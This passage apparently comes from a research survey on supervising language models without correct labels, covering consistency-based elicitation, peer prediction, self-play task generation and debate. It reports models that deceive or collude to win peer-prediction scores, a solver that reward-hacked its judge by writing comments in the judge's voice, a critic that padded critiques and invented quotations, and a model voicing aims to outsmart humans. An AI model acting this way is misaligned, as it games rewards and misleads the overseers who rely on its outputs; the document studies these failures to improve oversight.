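Canavan and colleagues also tested the methods on sequences of computer commands, some of which secretly downloaded and ran malicious software. They measured how often each method ranked a random malicious sequence as more suspicious than a random safe one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, no method that learned from those sequences scored above 0.75.

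#### Questions without a correct answer

The third test mixed GSM8K solutions with political claims that have no objectively correct label, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would give extreme scores to right and wrong solutions and middling scores to the political claims. The researchers measured what share of the variation in scores came from differences among the mathematics solutions. This share is 50% if a method scores both kinds of claim the same way, and near 100% if it works as intended. Every method stayed below 60%, including some that ranked the mathematics solutions well. The accompanying post, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), reports that the method that fed predictions back ended up marking all the liberal answers as correct.

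#### Combining probes and adding easy labels

Canavan and colleagues hoped that if one probe found the wrong feature, another in a group might find the right one. They combined up to 256 probes, reversing any that disagreed with the group on more than half of the examples. They also trained a probe on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger, hoping it would carry over to harder subjects. Other versions used these easy labels to weight the probes in a group, or trained one probe on the easy labels and the CCS loss together.

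No method did well on all three challenges. The easy labels gave the best result on the malicious commands. The probe trained only on number comparisons scored 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 with the 8-billion-parameter model, and its training did not depend on how many commands were safe. Groups built from the main directions of variation in the activations avoided the political-leaning error but failed on the online comments.

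### Two sets of labels that fit equally well

These failures could reflect weak models or crude methods, but a small example shows a limit that better search would not remove. Dana believes that heavier objects always fall faster, even in a vacuum. Two pairs of balls fall from the same height in a vacuum chamber:

| Claim | Label by the truth | Label by Dana's belief |
|---|---|---|
| The 2 kg ball lands before the 1 kg ball | False | True |
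| The 2 kg and 1 kg balls land together | True | False |
| The 10 kg ball lands before the 5 kg ball | False | True |
| The 10 kg and 5 kg balls land together | True | False |

Neither column contains a contradiction. Suppose the model treats the labels as equally likely to follow physics or Dana's theory, and gives each label a 99% chance of matching whichever theory applies. Any three labels from one column then make it almost certain which theory applies, so the model gives the fourth a probability of about 99%. The predictability part of ICM's score, before multiplying by α, is 4 × ln 0.99 = −0.04 for both columns. If the first two labels follow physics and the last two follow Dana's theory, each label has a probability of about 2% given the others, and this part of the score is −15.7. The search would reject the mixture, but it would not favor physics over Dana's theory, because both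 columns score the same.

Adding more rules of logic would not separate the two columns, because Dana's theory can satisfy them too. Adding a fact that conflicts with the theory, such as that a hammer and a feather landed together when an astronaut dropped them on the Moon, would help only if Dana had to label it True. Otherwise, Dana could label it False and remain consistent.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes an older version of this problem, from 2021 work by Christiano and colleagues. They contrasted a "direct translator", which reports what a model internally represents, with a "human simulator", which reports what a person would conclude from limited evidence. If that person is consistent, the simulator's answers will be consistent too.

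### What could favour the truth

Even if the model starts with nine-to-one odds in favour of physics, ICM's score hardly changes, because three labels from Dana's column are still enough to make the model assign a high probability to Dana's theory.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure that does reflect the difference. It defines coherence as the base-2 logarithm of the probability the model gives to all the labels together, so a more coherent set takes fewer bits to describe. Physics scores higher on this measure by log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits.

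That lead is fixed, while any difference in how predictable the labels are grows with the number of questions. Suppose Dana is often wrong on a harder set of questions. When predicting the truth, the model gives each correct answer a probability of 90%, but when predicting Dana, it gives each of Dana's answers 99%. Each question then adds log₂(0.99/0.90), or about 0.14 bits, in favour of Dana's labels, so with 24 or more questions Dana's set is the more coherent one. People most want label-free methods for hard questions, where a model may predict human opinion better than it predicts the truth.

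Qiu and colleagues agree that the useful information comes from the pretrained model. They prove a lower bound on accuracy that is highest when the model's probabilities are as close as possible to those of the process that generates correct answers, but they note that this does not make coherence the best method in practice. The bound also requires some correct labels. Suppose the model gives each of 1,000 correct answers a probability of about 93% given the others, so the whole set takes about 100 bits to describe. With 10,000 labels drawn at random, with repeats allowed, their formula guarantees an accuracy of about 80%, with 95% confidence. The guarantee falls to 36% with 1,000 labels and disappears with 400. It is only a conjecture that coherence alone can achieve the same result without explicitly fitting the labels.

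Their experiments do suggest that coherence carries information about truth. They asked GPT-5 for honest solutions to mathematics problems and for convincing but wrong ones, then scored both with a small model of 0.6 billion parameters. When the small model read the solutions one at a time, it gave the deceptive ones higher probabilities. The honest solutions scored higher when the score instead measured how much related solutions helped to predict one another. A deceiver who argued from a single false premise throughout, as Dana does, would be a harder test.

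High coherence is therefore good evidence that a set of labels follows some concept the model already has. To conclude that this concept is truth, a developer must also assume that no other concept would give labels for the same questions that are at least as coherent, as measured by the model. That assumption failed for the sun poems, the professor and the political statements, and Canavan and colleagues warn that developers can miss such a failure when they have no correct answers to check against.

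Correct labels can test the assumption, but only on questions where the truth and the rival theory disagree. In the example of the falling balls, one trusted label would rule out Dana's theory. Labels for number comparisons would not help, because Dana gets those right too. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, show in a formal model that correct feedback during training can, under certain circumstances, give an AI system an incentive to answer honestly. A person or some other source still has to supply that feedback.

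## Scoring answers by how well they predict other answers

When nobody has correct labels, other models' answers are another possible source of feedback. But rewarding agreement would encourage each model to give whatever answer it expects from the others. Economists who studied online reviews found the same problem with people. Their solution, called peer prediction, pays each person for how well their report predicts someone else's. The payments make honesty the best strategy for anyone who expects the others to be honest, even if nobody learns the truth. ICM, from Wen and colleagues, also scores how well labels predict one another, but all its labels come from one model, so it has no separate players with their own incentives.

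### Paying people for honest reports

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004; journal version 2005) worked out the method for product reviews in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*. In their example, a product is equally likely to be good or bad. Buyers of a good product have a good experience 85% of the time, and buyers of a bad one 45% of the time. If Ana has a bad experience, the product is probably bad, but the next buyer still has a 54% chance of a good experience. If the website paid Ana for agreeing with the next review, she would earn more on average by lying and writing a good review.

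Peer prediction instead turns Ana's review into a forecast of the next one. A bad review becomes a forecast that the next has a 54% chance of being good, and a good review becomes a forecast of 71%. The website pays Ana the logarithm of the probability that her forecast gave to the next buyer's actual review. An honest bad review earns 0.54 × ln 0.54 + 0.46 × ln 0.46 = −0.69 on average, while a false good review earns 0.54 × ln 0.71 + 0.46 × ln 0.29 = −0.75. Honesty therefore pays better, provided that the next buyer is honest too. (The website can add a constant so that nobody has to pay to write a review.)

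Honesty is one equilibrium, but so is every buyer writing a good review regardless of experience, since no buyer could gain by being the only one to switch. Each buyer then earns ln 0.71 = −0.34, compared with an average of −0.63 when everyone is honest. *Two Strongly Truthful Mechanisms for Three Heterogeneous Agents Answering One Question* (Schoenebeck and Yu, 2023) cites an online experiment in which participants coordinated on the best-paying reports in this way. Miller and colleagues suggest funding each reviewer's payment from another reviewer's, so that the group as a whole can't gain by colluding.

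The website also has to know the 85% and 45% figures in advance. Drazen Prelec's Bayesian Truth Serum, also from 2004, removes this requirement. It asks each participant for an answer and a forecast of everyone else's answers, then favours answers that are more common than forecast. Its guarantee requires an unlimited number of participants, whereas Schoenebeck and Yu's method needs only three. One person forecasts another's answer, sees the third person's answer and then revises the forecast.

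### One model's answer as a clue to another's

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted the three-person method to language models. Several participant models answer a question. For each pair, one model is the source and the other is the target. Another model, the expert, estimates the probability of the target's answer with and without seeing the source's answer. The source earns

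log Pr(target | source) − log Pr(target)

If the source's answer raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.8, the source earns ln(0.8/0.5), or about 0.47. If it lowers the probability from 0.5 to 0.2, the source loses about 0.92. A participant's score is its average over all targets and experts.

The expert first reads three earlier questions with both models' answers, which show how the two are related. It then reads the new question and the source's answer. A program records the probability the expert assigns to the target's actual text, so the expert never has to decide which answer is right. A second run leaves out all the source's answers.

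Suppose two models answer yes-or-no questions. Each honestly says yes half the time, and their honest answers match 80% of the time. Each source then has these average scores:

| What the models do | Average score |
|---|---|
| Both answer honestly | 0.19 |
| One reverses its answers, and the expert expects honesty | −0.64 |
| Both reverse their answers | 0.19 |
| Both always say yes, and the expert knows this | 0 |

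### What the two theorems establish

The first theorem assumes that each participant has a private answer, and that all participants and experts have a shared prior, meaning they agree on how likely every combination of these answers is. Qiu and colleagues prove that honest answers and honest forecasts then form an equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium gives a participant a higher average score. In equilibrium, a source's average score is the mutual information between its report and the target's. Altering a report cannot increase this mutual information, by the data processing inequality.

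No other equilibrium therefore gives the participants a higher score than the honest one. Training may still not reach the honest equilibrium, as with any equilibrium. An honest answer can also be wrong, since honesty here means reporting one's own answer.

Qiu and colleagues state that every player, including the experts, scores highest in the honest equilibrium, but their proof covers only the participants, and the claim is false for the experts. An expert's score is log Pr(target | source) + log Pr(target), which cannot exceed zero. It reaches zero if the participants always give the same answer, because the expert can then predict it with certainty. Schoenebeck and Yu avoid this problem by subtracting three times log Pr(target) from the source's score, which makes the total score of all players highest under honesty. Qiu and colleagues dropped the factor of three to make the scores more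 stable. Their experiments did not train the experts, but the change would matter if developers trained experts on these scores.

The second theorem allows different priors, as long as those of the participants and experts are independent draws from one distribution. It also assumes two limits. I₀ bounds how strongly any prior can link two participants' answers, and L₀ bounds how much any two priors can disagree about the probability of an answer. Let |A| be the number of possible answers. If the numbers of participants and experts are each at least

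[16(I₀ + L₀)/ε] × log[(I₀ + L₀)/ε + |A|/δ]

then, with probability 1 − δ, no player can gain more than ε by abandoning honesty alone. This theorem does not claim that the honest equilibrium pays the most. It also applies to a slightly different score, which averages the experts' probabilities before taking the logarithm.

The formula requires very large groups. If I₀ and L₀ are both 1, δ is 5%, and ε is 0.1 (about half the honest score in the table), a question with four options requires about 1,470 participants and as many experts. Free text of up to 1,023 characters, one of the paper's example answer spaces, requires about 1.6 million of each. Smaller groups might also work, but the theorem's guarantee doesn't cover the training experiment, which used four participants and one expert.

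### Training and testing with weak experts

Qiu and colleagues tested the score on 37,079 questions from 85 subjects, without using the correct answers. They first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. To restore its accuracy, they collected answers from four copies of Llama, one of which was told to deceive. A 135-million-parameter expert scored the answers, and the researchers used DPO to train the fine-tuned model on 120,000 pairs of high- and low-scoring answers.

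The model recovered most of its lost accuracy and did better than models trained with scores from a judge, whether the judge had 135 million or 7 billion parameters. But most of the answers came from honest copies, so the score only had to distinguish one dishonest source from an honest majority. The same training had little effect on an ordinary Llama model. The result is therefore good evidence that training with the score can undo this kind of damage, but not that it can teach a model something new.

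The researchers also tested whether scores could distinguish honest from deceptive versions of the same model. Model judges did worse than chance when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction improved as the size gap widened, and still worked when the participants were more than 100 times larger than the expert. Qiu and colleagues explain this by comparing the expert to a juror. A weak juror relies on witnesses more than a capable one, who can work out most of the answer alone, so honest testimony helps the weak juror much more and false testimony does more damage.

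Detecting deception is not the same as detecting mistakes, and a separate test measured how well scores correlated with correctness. The participants had between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters:

| Size of expert or judge | Peer prediction | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360 million | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
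| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Qiu and colleagues note that correlations between a continuous score and a right-or-wrong label tend to be low, but this does not explain the negative values. Those values mean that peer prediction with the largest expert tended to give wrong answers higher scores than right ones. The choice of expert therefore matters, and the researchers recommend testing candidates on tasks with known answers, which requires some correct labels.

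How well the scores track accuracy also depends on the subject. The correlation between average score and average accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.75 in physics, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. The researchers suggest that models' priors differ less in science and mathematics.

*Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar score differently. Three models of 1 to 2 billion parameters answer in turn, each seeing the earlier answers, and the last answer becomes the reference. The score *r* measures how much each earlier model's own response raises the probability that model gives to the reference. On three sets of mathematics problems, average accuracy rose by 2.2 to 4.3 percentage points, and the gains levelled off with repeated training.

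These gains are weak evidence for rewarding predictive answers, because the method gives such answers less weight. Each model trains on its own response with weight 1/(1 + e^(r/3)), where r is the response's score, so the weight is 0.27 for a score of 3 and 0.73 for a score of −3. The larger update for a low-scoring response makes that response more likely, even if it conflicts with the reference, although Feng and colleagues describe the update as a correction.

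### Lies that everyone tells

In the yes-or-no example, two models that always lie score as well as two honest ones. So do models that use any other consistent one-to-one relabelling of answers, because anyone who knew the code could recover the honest answers, so no information is lost. Schoenebeck and Yu explain that a mechanism without access to the prior cannot distinguish such a code from honesty, and they cite a proof that it cannot score honest answers strictly higher than coded ones. They consider these equilibria unnatural, since using the code takes as much effort as telling the truth.

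For yes-or-no questions, however, the code is just to lie every time. With four options, picking wrong answers at random would lose information, so liars would need a shared rule, such as always choosing the next option. The expert could also learn a code that only one model uses. If the three earlier questions showed that a model always reverses its answers, a capable expert could undo the reversal and score that model as highly as an honest one.

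When participants collude, lying can score higher than honesty. Qiu and colleagues varied the number of deceptive copies among four Llama participants. With a 7-billion-parameter Mistral expert, a single liar scored worse than the honest models, but two or three liars scored better. With a 360-million-parameter expert, honest models still scored higher when half the group lied, and the results were mixed when three of the four did. The researchers also calculated what each participant would have scored if it alone had changed its behaviour. With the small expert, honesty earned a higher score overall in every group.

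To address the objection that the score simply rewards similarity to an honest majority, they repeated the deception test with participants from different model families and with equal numbers of honest and deceptive models. Weaker experts still did better. The pattern also held for a model that ordinary training on human feedback had taught to mislead people. But they acknowledge that their theorems cover only one participant deceiving alone, and leave guarantees against collusion to future work.

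One remedy Miller and colleagues propose for collusion is to wait until all the reports are in, then choose at random which ones to compare. This makes it harder for people to coordinate, but copies of one language model can give the same false report without communicating.

Another remedy rewards two participants for agreeing more often on the same question than on different ones, so always saying yes earns nothing. Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016) studied a method of this kind in which honest answers score strictly higher than uninformative ones when each question has two possible answers. They also worked out when this holds for questions with more than two. According to Schoenebeck and Yu, such methods assume that the questions are alike and that each participant uses the same strategy on all of them. A model that lied only about certain subjects would violate the second assumption.

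### Predicting a mistake instead of reporting the truth

A participant may also know something about the others besides its own answer. Suppose a source believes that the answer is no, but is 90% sure that the target will say yes. The expert doesn't know this and starts at 50%. It moves to 80% for yes if the source says yes, and to 20% if the source says no. The source then expects these scores:

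- Honest "no": 0.9 × (−0.92) + 0.1 × 0.47 = −0.78
- False "yes": 0.9 × 0.47 + 0.1 × (−0.92) = 0.33

The source scores higher by repeating the mistake it expects from the target. This does not contradict the first theorem, which assumes that a participant's own answer is its only private information. Miller and colleagues describe the same problem with employees who tell the boss what the boss wants to hear. They recommend asking separately for any other information that would help predict the next report. A language model trained on text containing many people's mistakes may have a lot of such information.

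Qiu and colleagues argue that a well-informed source can still earn a high score by answering honestly, because someone who solves a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong. In principle, the expert could learn that when the source answers correctly, the target tends to make a particular mistake, but three earlier questions may not be enough for it to learn this.

If every participant shares a misconception, such as the earlier one about positive medical tests, the score cannot correct it. When the expert knows they all hold it, no answer can improve its forecast, so every participant scores zero. If the misconception is common but not universal, models that hold it can predict one another's wrong answers and score well, even if they are all completely honest in the theorem's sense.

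An answer's wording can affect the score more than its conclusion does. Suppose the target's answer has 500 tokens, and the source's style helps the expert raise the average probability of each token from 0.50 to 0.51. The source scores 500 × ln(0.51/0.50), or about 9.9, compared with 0.47 for raising the probability of a one-token conclusion from 0.5 to 0.8. Qiu and colleagues agree that the reasoning text dominates the score, which they see as an advantage because the score then reflects more than the final answer. But sources could also raise their scores by adopting a common style, even if their reasoning doesn't improve.

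### Training that never reaches equilibrium

Qiu and colleagues argue that training on the score gives models an incentive to converge on honest and informative answers. But that incentive depends on how the other models already behave. In the yes-or-no example, when the expert always expects honesty, a model gains by becoming more honest only if its partner is honest more than half the time. If both models start out lying more than half the time, each gains by lying more, and training pushes them towards the equilibrium in which both always lie.

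The DPO experiment did not test where such a process leads, because the model trained on a fixed set of answers while the other participants stayed the same. DPO also uses only the order of the scores, whereas the theorems assume that each participant maximises its average score. Miller and colleagues warn that their payments can fail to encourage honesty if people care about more than the average payment, for example because they dislike risk. Training only on rankings could also change the incentives.

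In *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) question whether peer prediction is worthwhile when some judgements can be checked. They show that people can avoid judging an item by coordinating on something easy to see, such as its label or picture. In a simpler scheme, a trusted evaluator judges a random sample of items. Participants earn a reward for agreeing with the evaluator on those items and a fixed payment on the rest. Gao and colleagues prove that this scheme gives stronger incentives for honesty than a large class of peer-prediction methods, while using fewer trusted judgements. But it requires evaluators whose judgements are right on average, and they may not exist for the hardest questions, where Qiu and colleagues most want to use peer prediction.

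## Games, self-play and tasks that a model sets itself

Peer prediction scores a player based on what other players say, so a group can earn high scores while being wrong. In a board game, the rules determine who won, whatever the players believe. A program can apply those rules to any finished game, so it can compute a reward for every policy that arises during training.

DeepMind's AlphaZero, from 2017, learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, without studying human games. Before each move, it searched ahead, using a neural network's estimates to decide which lines to explore. Training then adjusted the network to better predict the moves the search had favoured and the game's final result, which counted as +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. AlphaZero beat the strongest existing programs in all three games.

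Self-play also supplies an opponent of the right strength. Suppose a beginner has a 0.1% chance of beating a champion. Then 16 games between them have a 1.6% chance of including both a win and a loss, by the earlier formula for mixed groups. If a player instead faces a copy of itself, in a game without draws where the two take turns to start, it wins half the time, so 16 games almost certainly include both. The opponent improves whenever the player does, which keeps the contest balanced.

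The reward is guaranteed to agree with the result under the coded rules, but not to reflect anything the rules leave out, such as whether a game is instructive to watch. Beating an earlier version also does not always mean getting better. In rock-paper-scissors, a policy could switch from rock to paper, then to scissors, then back to rock, beating its previous version every time without making progress. Two-player zero-sum games do have equilibrium strategies that no opponent can exploit, but self-play does not always find them.

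### Many narrow games and a critic to choose them

Schaul proposes extending this kind of feedback to everything a system can do in language. In the proposal, a language game is a set of rules, written as code, that governs an exchange between one or more players, such as a negotiation or debate, and gives each player a score at the end. Nobody knows how to write one score that covers all good uses of language, but it is often possible to write a reliable score for a narrow game. A "meta-game" schedules which games the policy plays.

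Some of these games will teach bad habits, so Schaul adds a "meta-critic" that keeps the games whose overall effect is good. It can decide after the policy has played a game for a while, when harmful behaviour may be easier to spot than it was to predict. Schaul argues that the meta-critic needs less precision because it judges whole games rather than individual responses.

If a policy plays 500 games and writes 10,000 responses in each, a universal critic has to grade five million responses, while a meta-critic makes only 500 decisions, one per game. The meta-critic's estimates can also be imprecise. If its estimate of each game's effect is never off by more than two points, it will correctly classify every game that helps or harms by more than two points.

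But a closed system cannot measure a game's effect on the intended goal. The meta-critic needs a proxy, such as a set of test tasks, and choosing games by their effect on that proxy optimises the proxy. Searching through many games makes this worse. If 1,000 candidate games have no effect and the test's random error has a standard deviation of one point, about 23 games will still appear to help by more than two points.

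A meta-critic with an accurate test would also miss some harms. Majority-vote training raised accuracy for hundreds of steps before lowering it, so a verdict that is correct early in training can later become wrong. And if the meta-critic is a language model that reads the policy's responses, it may approve a game that teaches persuasion because the game has made those responses more persuasive. The meta-critic has to be as well aligned as a universal critic, though it can be less precise.

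Schaul's argument is more convincing for open systems, in which designers could read descriptions of the games, watch the policy's progress on each and remove any harmful games. It is weakest when the policy also invents the games. Schaul concedes that in that case there is no well-defined feedback for choosing among games, and leaves open whether a measure such as learning progress would keep the system aligned.

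### Absolute Zero

Several systems already let a model invent tasks within a fixed format. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, had one language model both propose programming tasks and solve them. Each task involves a program, an input and the resulting output, and comes in one of three types:

- Given the program and the input, predict the output.
- Given the program and the output, find an input that produces it. Any such input counts.
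- Given a description and half of a set of input-output examples, write a program that also handles the hidden half.

When the model proposes a program and an input, a code executor runs the program and records the output as the answer. The executor rejects programs that crash, use certain risky packages or give different outputs on two runs. The last check is only approximate, since a program that returns one value 90% of the time and another 10% of the time passes with probability 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%.

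A correct solution earns 1, a wrong one −0.5 and a badly formatted one −1. For a valid task, the proposer's reward depends on *s*, the share of the solver's tries that succeed:

reward = 0 if s = 0 or s = 1, and otherwise 1 − s

The proposer therefore gets the highest reward for a task that the solver completes in only one of its tries. But the solver usually fails every try at a very hard task, and the proposer then gets no reward. If the solver's true chance of success on each try is *p* and it makes *n* tries, the proposer's average reward is (1 − p) − (1 − p)ⁿ. With eight tries, this average is highest when *p* is about 26%.

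A 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model trained this way improved from 23.9% to 39.1% on mathematics benchmarks and from 56.6% to 61.6% on coding benchmarks. Its combined average was 1.8 points higher than that of the best comparable model trained on human-curated problems. The proposer's reward seems to have mattered less than the executor. A general Qwen model averaged 39.8% before training, 45.4% after training only the solver, and 46.8% after training both roles.

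The executor checks answers but not the reasoning behind them. A Llama model trained with the same method wrote that its aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans", and nothing in the reward would have discouraged this. Zhao and colleagues call it an "uh-oh moment" and conclude that such systems still need oversight.

### R-Zero

Most questions cannot be answered by running a program. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, replaced the executor with majority votes. They made two copies of a language model, a Challenger that writes mathematics questions and a Solver that answers each one ten times. If a share *p* of the answers match the most common one, which serves as the label, the Challenger earns

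1 − 2|p − ½|

minus a penalty for writing many similar questions. The reward is highest when half the answers agree:

| Measured share *s* or *p* | Absolute Zero proposer | R-Zero Challenger, before the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 30% | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 90% | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

In each round, the trained Challenger writes 8,000 questions. The system keeps the questions for which three to seven of the ten answers match the label, and the Solver trains on them with a majority-vote reward.

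Huang and colleagues checked the labels against answers from two stronger models, GPT-4o and Gemini, using separate samples of questions. The results for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model were:

| Round | Labels right according to GPT-4o | Labels right according to Gemini | Solver's average mathematics score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 42.6 |
| 1 | 79% | 71.0% | 48.1 |
| 2 | 69% | 56.2% | 48.4 |
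| 3 | 63% | 48.8% | 49.1 |
| 4 | Not measured | 42.2% | 46.5 |

Both reference models show a steep fall, though they can make mistakes too, which may explain part of the gap between them. The design makes such a fall more likely, because the Challenger gets the highest reward for questions that the Solver answers inconsistently, and a vote among those answers is unreliable.

Huang and colleagues doubt that wrong labels alone caused the Solver's decline, and suggest that training only on self-generated data may also reduce variety or amplify a model's biases. A 0.6-billion-parameter model peaked in round 1, when 70.6% of its labels were right, while the 4-billion-parameter model was still improving when only 48.8% of its labels were right. This comparison is not decisive, because the smaller model's score dropped by only 0.2 points in the next round, when its label accuracy fell to 53.4%.

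Using separate models to set and solve tasks helped. When one model did both, its score peaked after the first round, and by the third only 32.6% of its labels were correct. Absolute Zero also uses one model for both roles, but a code executor produces the answers, so the solver's errors cannot become labels.

### Later systems

Researchers have since extended the loop to new kinds of task. *Agent0* trains two agents from the same base model and lets them use software tools. *MM-Zero* (2026) applies the loop to models that read images. An 8-billion-parameter model's score on visual mathematics rose from 50.7% to 54.1% after three rounds, and its average accuracy was still improving after five. This is encouraging because R-Zero's model had declined by its fourth round, but five rounds are too few to rule out a later decline.

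*J-Zero* (2026) adds a judge that evolves alongside the challenger and the solver. In principle, a judge could extend the method to questions whose answers cannot be compared by voting. But adding one also reintroduces the risk that a judge trained on its own verdicts will get worse, as Li and colleagues' judge did.

Other designs use outside information. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) gives R-Zero's Challenger a few human-written examples and trains the Solver on a mix of human and generated questions of medium difficulty. It also describes SPICE, which takes its questions and answers from a large collection of documents.

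### Why difficulty and progress are not enough

Rewarding a model for setting difficult tasks helps to keep feedback informative. Huang and colleagues justify their reward with a result that the distance between the current policy and the best one has a lower bound proportional to p(1 − p), where *p* is the rate of agreement with the majority label. This bound is largest at p = 50%. But the "best" policy here is the one that best matches the majority label, whether or not that label is right.

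A question can also divide the Solver's answers without teaching it anything. For example, the Challenger might ask, "I tossed a coin this morning. Did it land heads?" If the Solver says yes half the time, the question earns the full reward of 1 before the penalty and passes the filter.

An executor rules out questions that have no answer, but not pointless ones. For example, a proposer could write a program that scrambles its input so thoroughly that the solver can only guess which digit comes out. The solver would be right 10% of the time, and with eight tries per question the proposer would earn an average reward of 0.47. Cowsik and colleagues rejected a similar reward for this reason.

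Rewarding improvement avoids tasks such as guessing a coin toss or a scrambled digit, because practice does not help with them. CPMobius, a 2026 system described by He and colleagues, rewards a "coach" model for changes in the performance of the "player" model it trains. This favours tasks from which the player is learning.

A reward for learning progress does not determine what is worth learning. Suppose one developer wants a model that gives honest medical advice, and another wants one that sells useless pills. If both measure progress by each task's own score, they will compute identical rewards for the same tasks and the same policy, so the reward cannot distinguish between their goals. Memorising a table of random numbers would also produce steady progress. Developers can instead measure progress on a separate set of test tasks, but then whoever chooses the tests decides what the reward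 favours.

A proposer can even create apparent progress by setting tasks that undo what the solver learned in the previous round. For example, one round's puzzles might use a code in which A stands for 1, and the next round's a code in which A stands for 2. The solver's score could rise from 10% to 90% in every round while its overall ability stayed the same.

### Debate as a game that honest answers should win

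Debate, proposed by Irving, Christiano and Amodei in 2018, is a language game designed to make the score depend on the truth. Two models argue about an answer, and a judge who could not have settled the question alone decides who wins. For example, one model writes a large change to a program, and its opponent claims that a function returns the wrong value. They narrow their disagreement to which version of a library is installed, which the judge can check without understanding the rest of the code.

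Debate can fail if a dishonest debater breaks an easy question into hard ones. Let x be the product of two huge secret primes. A quick test shows that x is not prime, but finding its factors is infeasible. A debater can claim that x is prime, divide the numbers between 1 and x into ten ranges and assert that none contains a factor. Both debaters know that at least one of these claims is false, but the honest one cannot tell which to challenge. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem and have found it in experiments as well as in theory.

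Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed the rules so that the honest side need not find the flaw:

1. A prover answers the question and breaks the argument into subclaims.
2. An estimator assigns probabilities to the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true or false together.
3. The prover picks a subclaim and breaks it down in turn. It also declares whether the estimator's earlier probability was too low, too high or about right.
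4. The process repeats until the claim is small enough for a person to judge.

In the last round, if the estimator's probability is 0.7 and the person judges the claim true, the prover gains 0.3 if it said "too low" and loses 0.3 if it said "too high". In earlier rounds, the prover gains by detecting inconsistencies between the estimator's successive probabilities. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains.

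Suppose that exactly one of ten subclaims is false and neither side knows which. The estimator can give each subclaim a 90% chance of being true and the whole argument a 0% chance. If the prover says "too low" about a random subclaim and that subclaim is then settled, the prover gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 once in ten, so its average gain is zero.

#### What the theorem guarantees

The result requires that the prover can correctly answer every subclaim in an honest argument, and that the argument is stable. An argument is stable if, when each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρε of changing. For example, if two thirds of studies find that a drug works, a quarter of those studies would have to be wrong before the majority changed, which gives ρ = 4. A proof that needs all of its 100 steps has ρ = 100.

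For an argument with *d* levels of subclaims, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that:

- If both conditions hold on nearly all questions, an honest prover's expected payoff is at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on nearly all of them, whatever the estimator does.
- Whatever strategy a prover uses, some estimator can hold its average payoff to the share of questions it answers correctly times 1/ρ^(d+1), plus a small error. This holds even if the argument is unstable.

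So if each condition fails on at most a share ε/ρ^(d+1) of questions, the prover answers more than a share 1 − 5ε of all questions correctly in every equilibrium where it commits to a strategy first and the estimator responds as well as it can. Both are allowed a small margin of error. The July 2026 version corrects the original theorem's definition of stability.

With ρ = 4, d = 3 and ε = 1%, the theorem guarantees 95% accuracy only if each condition fails on at most about 4 questions in 100,000. The honest prover's guaranteed payoff is 1/256, so the signal is weak. The bound on the estimator's computation grows with q × 2^(3q), where *q* is the number of subclaims per level. That factor is about 16,000 for four subclaims and 11 billion for ten.

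The result has other limits. The proof shows that a good estimator exists, but constructing it requires the true answers, so training would have to find one some other way. The guarantee covers only average payoffs, so individual debates can still reward the wrong side. If a true answer has only unstable arguments, the protocol rejects them, which is safe but gives the prover no credit. The theorem also assumes that human judgement is correct on the smallest claims. A person has to supply that judgement in each debate, so the protocol still needs human labels.

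#### When the judge is a model

If a model replaces the human judge, debate needs no human labels, but the judge can no longer be assumed correct. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested a simpler form of debate at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. One model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash family played both a solver, which answered mathematics problems, and a critic, which attacked the answers. A smaller, fixed model judged each exchange eight times. If six verdicts favoured the solver, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

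Without a critic, accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined as the judge became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. The solver had learned to insert comments in the judge's voice, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its responses contained them. Debate, which adds a critic, reached 74.7% and stayed near that peak. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between that result and the peak without a critic. Some of debate's stability may come from slower training, since its runs used a quarter of the learning rate and half of each batch trained the solver.

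The critic also tried to exploit the judge. In early runs without a word limit, its critiques grew longer until it won almost every debate. Kenton and colleagues think this probably happens by default, and they prevented it by limiting critiques to 50–150 words. The critic was instructed to confirm correct solutions, but it was rewarded only for defeating the solver, and by late in training it rarely conceded. With a weaker judge, it invented quotations. Letting the solver rebut the critic made that judge more reliable, although the solver also became more aggressive.

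A separate experiment rewarded the critic for persuading the judge of the correct verdict. The critic improved only slowly, even though another critic, trained only to classify solutions, learned to do so accurately. Knowing the correct verdict was therefore not enough to convince this judge.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) did not study training, but it identifies two conditions for debate to help a model judge. The critic must be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Human judges may check the critic's claims more often than model judges do, a difference reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026).

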